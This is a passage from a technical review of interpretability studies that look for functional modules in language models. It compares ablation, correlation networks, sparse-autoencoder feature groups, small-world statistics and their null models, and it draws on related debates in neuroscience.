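However, the damage extended beyond language. The damaged Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't do any task given in words. By contrast, people who lose much of their language after brain damage can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. Some of the selected coordinates may also be outliers that every task depends on, and the random controls weren't matched for such outliers. In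 Gemma-2B, removing a random 1% of coordinates lowered the score by 9.5 points, although removing a random 0.5% lowered it by less than one. Perhaps one of the random draws included such an outlier.

For reasoning, the researchers compared hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (1 to 20), then tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics. For social understanding, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They then tested the models on questions about where a character would look for an object. Here are the results for seven of the ten models, as percentages correct:

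| Model | Maths, intact | Reasoning units removed | Random removed | False beliefs, intact | Social units removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
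| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues found a reasoning network in three models: Phi-3.5-Mini, Gemma-1.1-7B and Llama-2-13B. They found a social network in four. Judging by the numbers, these seem to be Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found no specialised network in the rest.

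Even the positive results are weak. The intact Llama-2-13B scores only four points above guessing in mathematics. The researchers expected more damage on harder questions, but in Phi-3.5-Mini, the model with the largest effect, the gap between selected and random removal was greatest on the easiest ones. Scores on harder questions have less room to fall, so this result doesn't rule out a reasoning network.

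Poor performance before any units were removed explains some of the failures. The three models missing from the table (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon-7B) scored close to chance on the social test overall, so removing units could show little. Qwen2.5-7B had the best intact scores on both tests, so poor performance can't explain why selective removal hurt it no more than random removal. In Qwen2.5-3B, random removal hurt performance on false-belief questions far more than removing the supposed social units did.

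The localisers may be flawed. Hard sums have longer numbers than easy ones, so a coordinate that responds to three-digit numbers would look like a reasoning unit. The social localiser has only ten stories per condition, while a model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 coordinates. About 1,310 of these would pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01 by chance alone, which is as many as the top 1% contains. The selected social units could therefore be mostly noise.

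### Networks of skills and weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked at a much coarser scale. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, in Llama 2 and two related models. They used ChatGPT to label the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require, such as planning or working memory. Then they pruned each model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained.

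To connect a skill $s$ to a matrix $k$, they summed over the datasets $d$:

$$B_{sk}=\sum_d n_{sd}\,\bigl(1-|\Delta\text{acc}_d|\bigr)\,f_{dk}$$

Here $n_{sd}$ is the number of questions in the dataset that need the skill, $\Delta\text{acc}_d$ is the change in accuracy after pruning, and $f_{dk}$ is the fraction of the matrix that survived. Two skills are strongly linked if they connect to the same matrices, and two matrices are strongly linked if they connect to the same skills. The researchers divided both networks into communities with the Louvain algorithm.

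The communities of skills did not match standard cognitive categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and pruning level tested. The communities of matrices had different mixtures of skills, but that need not mean specialisation, because the pruning method treats attention and MLP matrices differently, which could produce separate communities.

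The researchers then fine-tuned the models on datasets associated with a community, updating only that community's matrices. For comparison, they updated either the same number of randomly chosen matrices or all the matrices. Updating the community's matrices changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over updating randomly chosen ones. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

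Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are spread widely through the model. Fine-tuning tests this only indirectly, because it shows where a model can learn to improve at a skill rather than where the skill already is. The residual stream connects all the layers, so fine-tuning randomly chosen matrices may produce the same adjustment even if the original skill depends on a few particular neurons. Removing one community at a time and testing all the skills after each removal would be more informative.

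### Training models to form clusters

If models don't divide neatly on their own, researchers can train them to. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured clusterability, the share of squared weight in a matrix that connects inputs and outputs in the same cluster. They then added this measure to the training objective, so that the model earned a reward for keeping weight inside clusters. In Pythia-70M, the change was dramatic:

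| Clusters | Expected by chance | Ordinary model | After training for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or eight clusters, the ordinary model was no more clustered than chance. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, nearly all the weight was inside the clusters. Starting from better clusters made no lasting difference, so the researchers could choose them arbitrarily.

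But the new clusters were no more specialised. Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma and found no clear division of tasks. Neither the clustered Gemma nor the ordinary one had clusters that handled particular kinds of chemistry question, and the clustered model performed worse on them. In an image classifier, clusters specialised in classes such as ships or trucks with or without the special training.

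Separating the weights during training can still make circuits smaller. The ordinary image classifier used 61% more parameters on average to recognise a class than the clustered one did. The researchers suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong scale. Another possible reason is that separating one matrix doesn't isolate its clusters from the rest of a language model, because their outputs go back to the shared residual stream, where later heads and MLPs can mix them.

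### Why the results differ

The choice of unit explains much of the apparent conflict. In the 46-task study, neurons for different domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, and each task's set contains only one in a thousand neurons. Such small sets would barely affect an analysis of whole matrices. Small sets of neurons inside the matrices could therefore specialise even though Bhandari and colleagues found no match with cognitive categories.

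Clusterability measures how well a model's weights separate into clusters, not whether different neurons affect different answers. Two sets of neurons can affect different answers while reading from and writing to the same residual-stream coordinates, so a model can have some division of labour even if its weights form no separate clusters. Separating the weights also does not necessarily create a division of labour.

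The choice of unit may also explain why damage to language units had such different effects. Removing an MLP neuron takes away one contribution to the residual stream, whereas removing a residual coordinate takes away what every earlier component wrote there, which is much more likely to reduce a model to gibberish. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* zeroed the top 5% of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The answer contained grammatical errors, but the physics was still right. When the physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed instead, the grammar was good but the physics was wrong. Still, a single answer from one model is weak evidence that grammar and reasoning can be impaired separately.

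The studies also used different signals to select units. Yu et al. and AlKhamissi et al. used activity, while the 46-task study used influence on the answer. Neurons' activity can match a broad topic even if the neurons don't help with the task. In Shilov et al.'s comparison, activity was much worse than influence for finding groups that affect predictions.

The choice of tasks also affects what a selected unit can tell us. Comparing a neuron's activity on two nearly identical problems cancels out much of its response to the general subject, leaving its response to what distinguishes one answer from the other. The social localiser compares different stories, so a selected unit could be responding to almost anything that differs between them.

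It isn't clear how much model size contributes. AlKhamissi and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the smallest of the large models in the 46-task study has 24 billion. The studies also used different methods, so either size or method could explain why reasoning networks were clearer in the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model for testing this, because it does well on both the mathematics and false-belief tests but showed no specialised network under the localisers. If attribution found separate sets of neurons for those tasks, the problem would more likely be the localisers than the model's size.

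Researchers could use the same model to test whether neuron groups found without labels correspond to the tasks people care about. Yu and colleagues have already divided the model's neurons into modules. Researchers could check whether the top neurons for arithmetic fall mainly in the mathematics module. They could then remove that module and compare the damage to arithmetic, grammar and social reasoning with the damage from removing random neurons from the same layers.

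## Co-activation networks of learned features

Neuron groups may match human categories poorly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. A second neuron that responds to computer security would be active with it on some texts but not others, and a single link between the two neurons would have to represent both cases. Some researchers therefore build the network from learned features instead of neurons, hoping that each feature has a single meaning.

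### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector from the model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, it turns a vector $x$ into feature activations $z$, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z)$$

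Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching row of $D$ is the direction the feature contributes. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ discourages using many features at once. One such autoencoder turns the 4,096 residual coordinates at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B into 32,768 features, with about 64 active per token.

A transcoder has a similar form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's neurons. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, and its features account for the rest of the output.

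Features also have drawbacks as nodes. They require a second round of training, and when Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders of different designs on the same layer, the feature directions matched only weakly. A feature network therefore depends on the choice of autoencoder, much as a network of residual coordinates depends on the choice of axes. In addition, 24 of the 25 autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues list left 11% to 16% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

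It is also unclear how much features improve on neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features in Google's Gemma 3 models are "neurons in disguise". In some of the paper's matched pairs, the feature and the neuron write in nearly the same direction but read from rather different directions, so they can still be active on different tokens. Where the two are near-copies, replacing neurons with features as the network's nodes will hardly change its links.

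### A "connectome" of Gemma 3

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ruixuan Deng and Zehao Jin compared feature networks with the brain's cortex. They took skip transcoders from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public set of interpretability tools, which gave them 16,384 features for each MLP layer of Gemma 3 270M and 1B. They recorded the features over one million tokens of educational web text and built one network per layer. Both models had four properties known from cortical networks, at similar values:

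- Small-world structure: a node's neighbours are often linked to one another, but a few steps are enough to get from any node to any other.
- Modular communities, in the sense used for neurons and heads.
- Scale-free hubs: the share of nodes with $k$ links falls roughly as a power of $k$, so a few nodes have far more links than the rest.
- Structural–functional dissociation: activity doesn't closely follow the wiring.

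Deng and Jin don't say in their abstract how they defined a link or which null models they used, and the result depends heavily on both. Each layer has about 134 million pairs of features. Suppose every feature were active on a random 0.1% of a million tokens. Two features would share one token on average, but about 490,000 pairs would share five or more by chance. Linking all of these pairs would give each feature an average of about 60 links, even though the features were unrelated.

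Features that are active on many tokens will also become hubs unless the link measure corrects for frequency. Dissociation is the least distinctive of the four properties, because any two unrelated measurements would show it. Li and colleagues found almost no relation between weights and activity in attention heads, but this doesn't make the heads brain-like.

Deng and Jin also report that the hubs and communities have interpretable meanings, ranging from how words split into tokens to syntax, semantics and word forms. These meanings are more informative about the model than the shape of the network, but they describe what the features respond to, not what the features do.

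### Triangles that come from arithmetic

The small-world claim is the easiest to examine, because neuroscientists have argued about it for years. It rests on two numbers. The clustering coefficient $C$ is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked, averaged over all nodes. The path length $L$ is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. The small-world index compares both with a null network:

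$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\text{null}}}{L/L_{\text{null}}}$$

A network with $C$ = 0.4 and $L$ = 2.2 has a small-world index of 4/1.1, or about 3.6, if its null network has $C$ = 0.1 and $L$ = 2.0. An index above 1 counts as small-world, so almost any network looks small-world when compared with a null network that has too few triangles.

Correlations produce triangles by arithmetic. For any three signals,

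$$r_{AC}\;\ge\;r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If signals A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.28 or more. This is because the correlation between two signals is the cosine of the angle between them, after subtracting their means. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 74 degrees apart, which gives a correlation of 0.28. If A and C are related only through B, they correlate at 0.64.

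Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, showed that correlation networks are more clustered than random networks, and more likely to count as small-world, regardless of what they describe. Partial correlation has the opposite bias. The usual null model rewires the links at random, which destroys the triangles produced by the arithmetic of correlation along with any real ones. Zalesky and colleagues therefore proposed null networks that keep the structure that correlation creates. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* extends the objection to mutual information, at least for Gaussian signals.

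A small-world result can still hold under a better null model. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, compared three null models on correlations in grey-matter volume between 90 brain regions. They used scans of 31 healthy young people and 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia. The healthy group's network was small-world under all three null models, but the small-world index depended on which one was used. In denser networks, the direction of the differences between the groups also depended on the null model. They concluded that none of the three was perfect.

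Whether the bound matters for feature networks depends on how links are measured. It holds for Pearson correlations between on/off signals, but two links guarantee a third only when they are strong. Suppose feature B is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, A on 500 of those and C on the other 500. B correlates with each of them at 0.71, yet A and C are never active together. A general feature with two specific ones under it could easily behave like this. The bound is stricter for intersection over union, where two links of 0.8 guarantee a third of at least 0.6. Counts corrected for frequency, like the z-scores of Shilov and colleagues, have no comparably simple bound.

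But co-activation also produces triangles in a way that doesn't depend on the bound. If 50 features are active on a token, every pair of them is co-active, so that one token produces 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triangles. Requiring many shared tokens removes one-off coincidences, but features that respond to the same common word will still form a fully linked group. The objection therefore does apply to feature co-activation, and random rewiring would be too weak a test. A better null model would shuffle which features are active on which tokens, keeping each feature's total number of activations and each token's number of active features, and then rebuild the network, although this would still leave the common-input confound.

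*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that null models for transformers should preserve the architecture, the order of the layers, the density of links and each node's number of links. It warns that if researchers don't specify such choices, claims about small-world structure or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices".

### Groups that trace a continuous concept

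Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that together represent a quantity with many values, such as temperature or colour. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that differed only in such a value, the activations at layer 19 formed simple shapes. Ages lay along a line, days of the week around a circle and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. The autoencoders split these shapes into overlapping pieces. When the value was a calendar year, some features tracked the last digit, and so activated on years ten apart, while others tracked the decade.

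Correlation is a poor way to find such groups, because features for Monday and Thursday belong together but may never be active at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted the Ising model that Xu later used for attention heads. Like Xu, they ignored the sign of the couplings, so features that exclude each other can still be grouped. They divided the network into groups with the Louvain algorithm.

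One study compared measures of the link between features by testing which ones separated three concepts (colours, days and temperature), using the three most relevant features for each. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, worked best. Pearson correlation and the similarity of the features' directions failed. The test covered only nine features, and conditional co-activation, unlike Ising couplings, doesn't require fitting a statistical model. Its success also suggests that features for the same concept are often active together, since the probability would be near zero if they excluded one another.

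The full search, which used no labels, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They studied age with labelled prompts, but they report no group for it from the search.

They validated the groups by reconstruction. In artificial data with 48 known shapes hidden in 128 dimensions, the groups matched the true shapes, and decoding each group's features reproduced its shape. In Llama, they checked that each group's features traced out a coherent low-dimensional shape. They didn't remove the groups or steer the model with them, but they moved the model's activations along the known curves, and its descriptions of the temperature, for example, changed smoothly. They had fitted those curves to labelled prompts, so this shows that the model uses the concept, but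 not that it depends on the features in the group. They call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable".

### Steering and removing groups of features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, intervened on groups of features. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For a prompt about the capital of China, they kept the five most active features at each token and linked features in adjacent layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 over the prompt. They dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each connected component of the remaining network was a candidate group.

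They then asked the model a question in new wording, zeroed the group for something in the question and amplified the group for something else. If they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, for example, the model answered "English". These are the average success rates:

| What they replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (China by Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
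| The relation (capital by language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both at once | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Replacing only the relation never steered the model towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. The groups did better than single features. Using only the most influential feature of each group lowered the success rates for country facts to 83%, 83% and 75%. Most groups were also fairly specific. Removing the country groups left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. The verb groups were the exception, and removing them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

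These are much more direct tests of function than a small-world index, but they are weaker evidence about co-activation than they seem. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and a rare feature may be active on just one of them. Two features active only on the word "China" in that prompt correlate at exactly 1, whatever they respond to in other texts. The correlation step may therefore do little more than collect features active on the same word. A useful control would amplify the strongest features at that word in every layer, without computing correlations.

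Deng and colleagues also chose the groups by hand, partly by removing candidates and checking how the answers changed, so the success rates partly reflect that selection. When they tried translation with transcoders instead of autoencoders, steering worked only about 27% of the time.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by the tasks they respond to rather than the tokens they share. It divides the autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 "parcels", a term for regions of a brain map. This division scored best among those tested, which ranged from 10 to 300 parcels. Because 270 is near the top of that range, finer divisions might have scored higher.

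Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The test statistics imply an average difference of about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. But the linked parcels were more active on the relevant tasks, and suppressing a feature that is barely active changes almost nothing. Sun, Lu and colleagues had already used intervention effects to choose which parcels to link to a capability, so unless they tested on separate examples, the test partly repeats that selection. Comparing linked and unlinked parcels that are equally active on the same new examples would address both problems.

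## What correlation and ablation show about function

The main studies differ at almost every step between recording a model's activity and saying what its parts do. The table compares six of them. The row for Liu and colleagues covers their first ICA study.

| Study | Node | Signal | Link | Grouping | Null model | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MLP output | Value at each token | Weight for a shared source | ICA, then a threshold | None | Zero the groups, or keep only them | Random 15% of units (GPT-2 only) |
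| Zheng and colleagues | Residual coordinate | Value at each token | Pearson correlation | None; ranks hubs by total link strength | None | Zero the top 1% | Random 1%; most active 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Attention head | Length of output | Plain and partial correlation | Louvain | Scrambled signals, rewired links, shuffled heads and labels, random weights | None | – |
| Xu | Attention head | Largest attention weight, split at the median | Ising coupling | Spectral clustering | Random sorting of texts (OLMoE only) | Zero one group | Five random groups of the same size |
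| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neuron | Attribution, top five per layer | z-score of shared prompts | Leiden | Neurons swapped between groups | Zero the group, the rest of its layers, or both | The swapped groups |
| Yu and colleagues | MLP neuron | Average size of activation per text | High activity on the same texts | Neurons and texts sorted in turn | None; compares other clustering methods | None in the main paper | – |

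No two of these studies grouped the same kind of node in the same model, so nobody can compare their groups directly. Li et al. and Shilov et al. both studied Llama-3.1-8B, but one team grouped attention heads and the other grouped neurons. Xu also grouped heads, but in different models.

The studies also use different controls. Li and colleagues tested their network against several null models but did not intervene on a language model. Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues removed units but report no network built from scrambled recordings. Among the studies covered here, only Shilov and colleagues applied the same interventions to shuffled groups as to real ones. This tests whether it matters which neurons are grouped together, whereas removing random units tests only whether the chosen units matter more than average.

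### Correlation from a shared input

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both respond to a signal $s$ in the residual stream, and neither affects the other:

$$A=2s+e_A,\qquad B=2s+e_B$$

The signal and the two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. Each head has variance 4 + 1 = 5. The covariance between the heads is 4, all of it from $s$, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

If researchers can measure $s$, they can remove this link by controlling for $s$. Each head's correlation with $s$ is 2/√5, or about 0.89, which squares to 0.8. The partial correlation between the heads, given $s$, is therefore (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.

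But suppose they have only a noisy copy, $z=s+n$, where $n$ is independent noise with variance 1. Each head correlates with $z$ at 2/√10, or about 0.63, and the square of that is 0.4. The partial correlation is now

$$r_{AB\cdot z}=\frac{0.8-0.4}{1-0.4}=0.67$$

Controlling for a noisy copy of $s$ removes only part of the false correlation. If the noise has variance $v$, the remaining correlation is $0.8v/(0.2+v)$. Even a copy that correlates with $s$ at 0.95 ($v = 0.1$) leaves a correlation of 0.27.

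Heads in a real model are likely to share many signals. Suppose heads A and B each add up the same four independent signals, plus independent noise of their own, and every signal and noise term has variance 1. The two heads then correlate at 0.8. Controlling perfectly for one of the four signals lowers the correlation only to 0.75.

Li and colleagues controlled only for the length of the initial residual stream, not its direction. Signals of +1 and −1 can give the same length, and then the length may not correlate with the signal at all, so controlling for it subtracts nothing. They acknowledge that their corrected network still doesn't distinguish direct interactions from shared upstream influences.

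Adding more controls doesn't solve the problem. If component A is in an earlier layer than component B, A can affect B only through the residual stream. B's input completely determines its output, so controlling perfectly for that input would leave no variation in B's output to correlate with A. This would remove correlations caused by A's real influence on B along with the spurious ones.

Controlling for a variable that depends on two attention heads can create a correlation between them, even if their activities are independent. For example, if the activities of heads A and B are independent with variance 1, and $z$ is their sum plus independent noise with variance 1, their partial correlation given $z$ is −0.5. To find out whether A affects B, researchers have to change A's activity and see whether B's changes.

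### The same correlation with different functions

Even a correlation that isn't accidental doesn't show what the components do together. Xu describes three situations that could produce the same cluster of heads. The heads may carry out a function together. They may share an upstream driver but add little to the output, or all add the same thing. Or the rest of the network may cancel what they add.

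Ablation can separate these situations. Suppose heads A and B are active on exactly the same prompts, so they correlate at 1. The table shows how the right answer's score on those prompts changes when researchers remove one or both heads. In the third row, the two heads cancel each other.

| What the heads do | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together raise the score by 4, but only if both are active | −4 | −4 | −4 |
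| Raise the score by 4 if either is active | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| A adds 4 and B subtracts 4 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

The recorded activity is identical in all three cases, so no method that uses only activity could tell them apart. Removing both heads doesn't distinguish the first case from the second, and removing only A doesn't distinguish the first from the third. Removing each head separately distinguishes all three, but researchers still need to remove both together to tell the second case from one where neither head does anything. Larger groups need many more removals, so Shilov and colleagues could test every combination for a group of six neurons but not for one of 100.

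The opposite error is also possible, because components of one circuit can be uncorrelated. Suppose A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third component computes their product, $C=AB$. C is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of A, and the same holds for B. All three pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and so are the partial correlations. A correlation network would leave the three components unlinked, although A and B together determine C.

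Components that work at different tokens can also look unrelated. In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name where it occurs, while the name movers act at the end of the sentence. Li and colleagues correlated the activity of heads at the same token, so their links don't directly measure cooperation across tokens. Shifting one signal by a fixed number of tokens wouldn't help much, because the distance between the two positions varies from sentence to sentence.

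### The debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated similar problems for decades. Karl Friston distinguishes functional connectivity, which is correlation between the activity of different parts of a system, from effective connectivity, which is the influence one part exerts on another. Neuroscientists usually have to infer effective connectivity, for example with dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit hypotheses about which regions drive which others. Li and colleagues suggest adapting these ideas to transformers.

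Researchers can directly measure one head's influence on others in a language model by changing its output and running the rest of the model. Each run shows the effect on every head in later layers, so for GPT-2 Small, 132 runs per text, one for each head outside the last layer, would cover all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The results would include effects that pass through other components. Isolating the direct effects would take more runs, using the kind of path replacement that Wang and colleagues used to find the indirect-object circuit.

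In *Model connectivity*, Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues (2023) make two objections to functional connectivity in brain scans. Breathing, heartbeats and movement add noise that rises and falls together in different regions, so two regions can correlate without sharing any information. The correlations also don't show what a network does, so researchers have to guess its function from its position in the brain.

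Their alternative predicts the activity at each point of the cortex from features of what a person hears, such as the meanings of the words, and then groups the points whose predictions weight these features similarly. They tested this on scans of people listening to stories. With 12 of their networks, the predictions for a person left out of the fitting correlated with the measured activity at 0.13 on average. Networks from functional connectivity reached at most about 0.07. But the test favors their method, because it used the same kind of feature weights that the method groups by.

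The objection about function still applies to language models, though the one about noise mostly doesn't, because researchers can read every value exactly. Researchers could try the same remedy by predicting each head's activity from features such as word frequency, position in the text and whether a word has appeared before. This would describe what each group of heads responds to. However, heads that share an input would still fall into the same group, and the description wouldn't show how those heads affect the model's predictions.

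Ablation has critics in neuroscience too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard brain-research methods to a simulated computer chip whose design is fully known. They removed its transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some removals stopped only one game, but calling the removed parts "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because each transistor performs a small step in an operation such as addition, and only one of the three games happened to need that step.

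Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help to add numbers. The model also uses many of these neurons to answer questions about hours, months and weekdays, so researchers who tested only calendar questions might have called them calendar neurons.

One reply to Jonas and Kording is that three video games are poor tests, because each game combines thousands of simple operations. Removing a transistor while the chip does many simpler tasks might reveal the step that transistor performs. This is a reason to measure how ablating a group affects a wide range of tasks, including some that seem unrelated to the group's supposed function.

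In *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) criticised studies that select data because of an effect and then use the same data to measure it. Suppose 100 heads have no effect on a task, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will average about 2.5, but the same head's measured effect on new texts will average zero.

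Using separate data to select and test groups avoids the bias that comes from reusing the same data. Collecting more brain scans is expensive, but new text for language models is nearly unlimited. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on new prompts, but Xu found and tested groups on the same 2,000 texts.

### What ablation puts in a component's place

Ablation directly tests a component's influence, but the result depends on what replaces the component's normal output. Researchers usually replace it with zero, but they can also use the component's average output or its output on another prompt.

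Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. They gave four models pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. Let a component have the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Replacing $a$ with a new value $v$ then gives the dose

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

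A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

For example, suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, is a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which takes the neuron well below its value on the false one. On the false statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore gives the model a stronger sign of falsehood than either statement normally would, rather than removing the neuron's information about truth.

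This is a problem for all four ablation studies in the comparison table, because their main experiments set units to zero. Xu calls the method destructive and acknowledges that the difference between OLMoE and the other two models could reverse with a milder replacement. Shilov and colleagues zero nearly all the MLP neurons in several layers, a drastic change that could inflate the damage in their layer test. But if a prediction survives that change because a few neurons remain, the harshness of the test makes the result more convincing.

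### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the other name. Removing the three name-mover heads changes this gap by only 0.28 points, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

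A backup may do almost nothing while the main heads work, so a search in the intact model can miss it. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much more each head $u$ matters once a chosen set of heads $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed after }S)-\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. When $S$ was the three name movers, a known backup ranked above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. With the best method that used only the intact model, this happened 67% of the time.

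To check that this wasn't a general effect of damage, they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The ranking is still far from perfect. Its average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked heads are correct, was 0.557, with only eight known backups among the 141 candidate heads.

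If removing a group of heads does little damage, researchers could check whether other heads have become more important before concluding that the group has no function. This check can't replace a search for groups, because it requires knowing which heads to remove first.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that account for just over half of the verdict's strength. They varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of components further along. For doses between −1 and 1, most contributions followed a straight line:

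$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 testable components, and negative for 52 of those 68. A component with a negative slope always opposes the main signal. When ablation removes the signal, this opposition also disappears, so the component seems to have started helping.

The two accounts can describe the same component. Suppose its contribution is $0.5-0.5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ scales the main signal. In the intact model, $\lambda$ is 1 and the component contributes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. When the main signal is removed, $\lambda$ is 0 and the component contributes 0.5, so it looks like a backup that has switched on. A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one whose contribution changes steadily with $\lambda$, because it tests only one level of ablation.

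Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines using three doses and then tested them on two doses in between. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This supports a steady slope, but the evidence comes mainly from one task. The researchers chose components whose output weights raise or lower words for truth and falsehood, so the share of negative slopes may not hold for components in general. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

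Negative slopes also matter when removing a component improves a model. Removing a component that reduces overconfidence can make the right answer more likely, even though the component has a function. The improvement that Xu found in the mixture-of-experts model therefore doesn't prove that the removed heads only added noise.

### Components that everything depends on

Removing hubs harms almost any task. Zheng and colleagues compared hubs with the most active coordinates in five sizes of Qwen2.5. Removing 1% of coordinates, whether hubs or the most active, reduced accuracy by at least 20%, and removing hubs did more damage in every model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the 10% of coordinates with the weakest links reduced accuracy by only 2.86%.

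The strength of a coordinate's links therefore helps to predict whether the model can do without it. But it doesn't show what the coordinate does, especially since some hubs may be outlier coordinates that the whole model relies on.

Neurologists look for a double dissociation to rule out general damage. In a double dissociation, injury to one region impairs task A much more than task B, and injury to another region does the reverse. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily explain both results. For a language model, researchers would remove each group of neurons or attention heads separately and test every task after each removal. As the microprocessor study shows, even a clear double dissociation wouldn't reveal what either group computes.

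### Models with random weights

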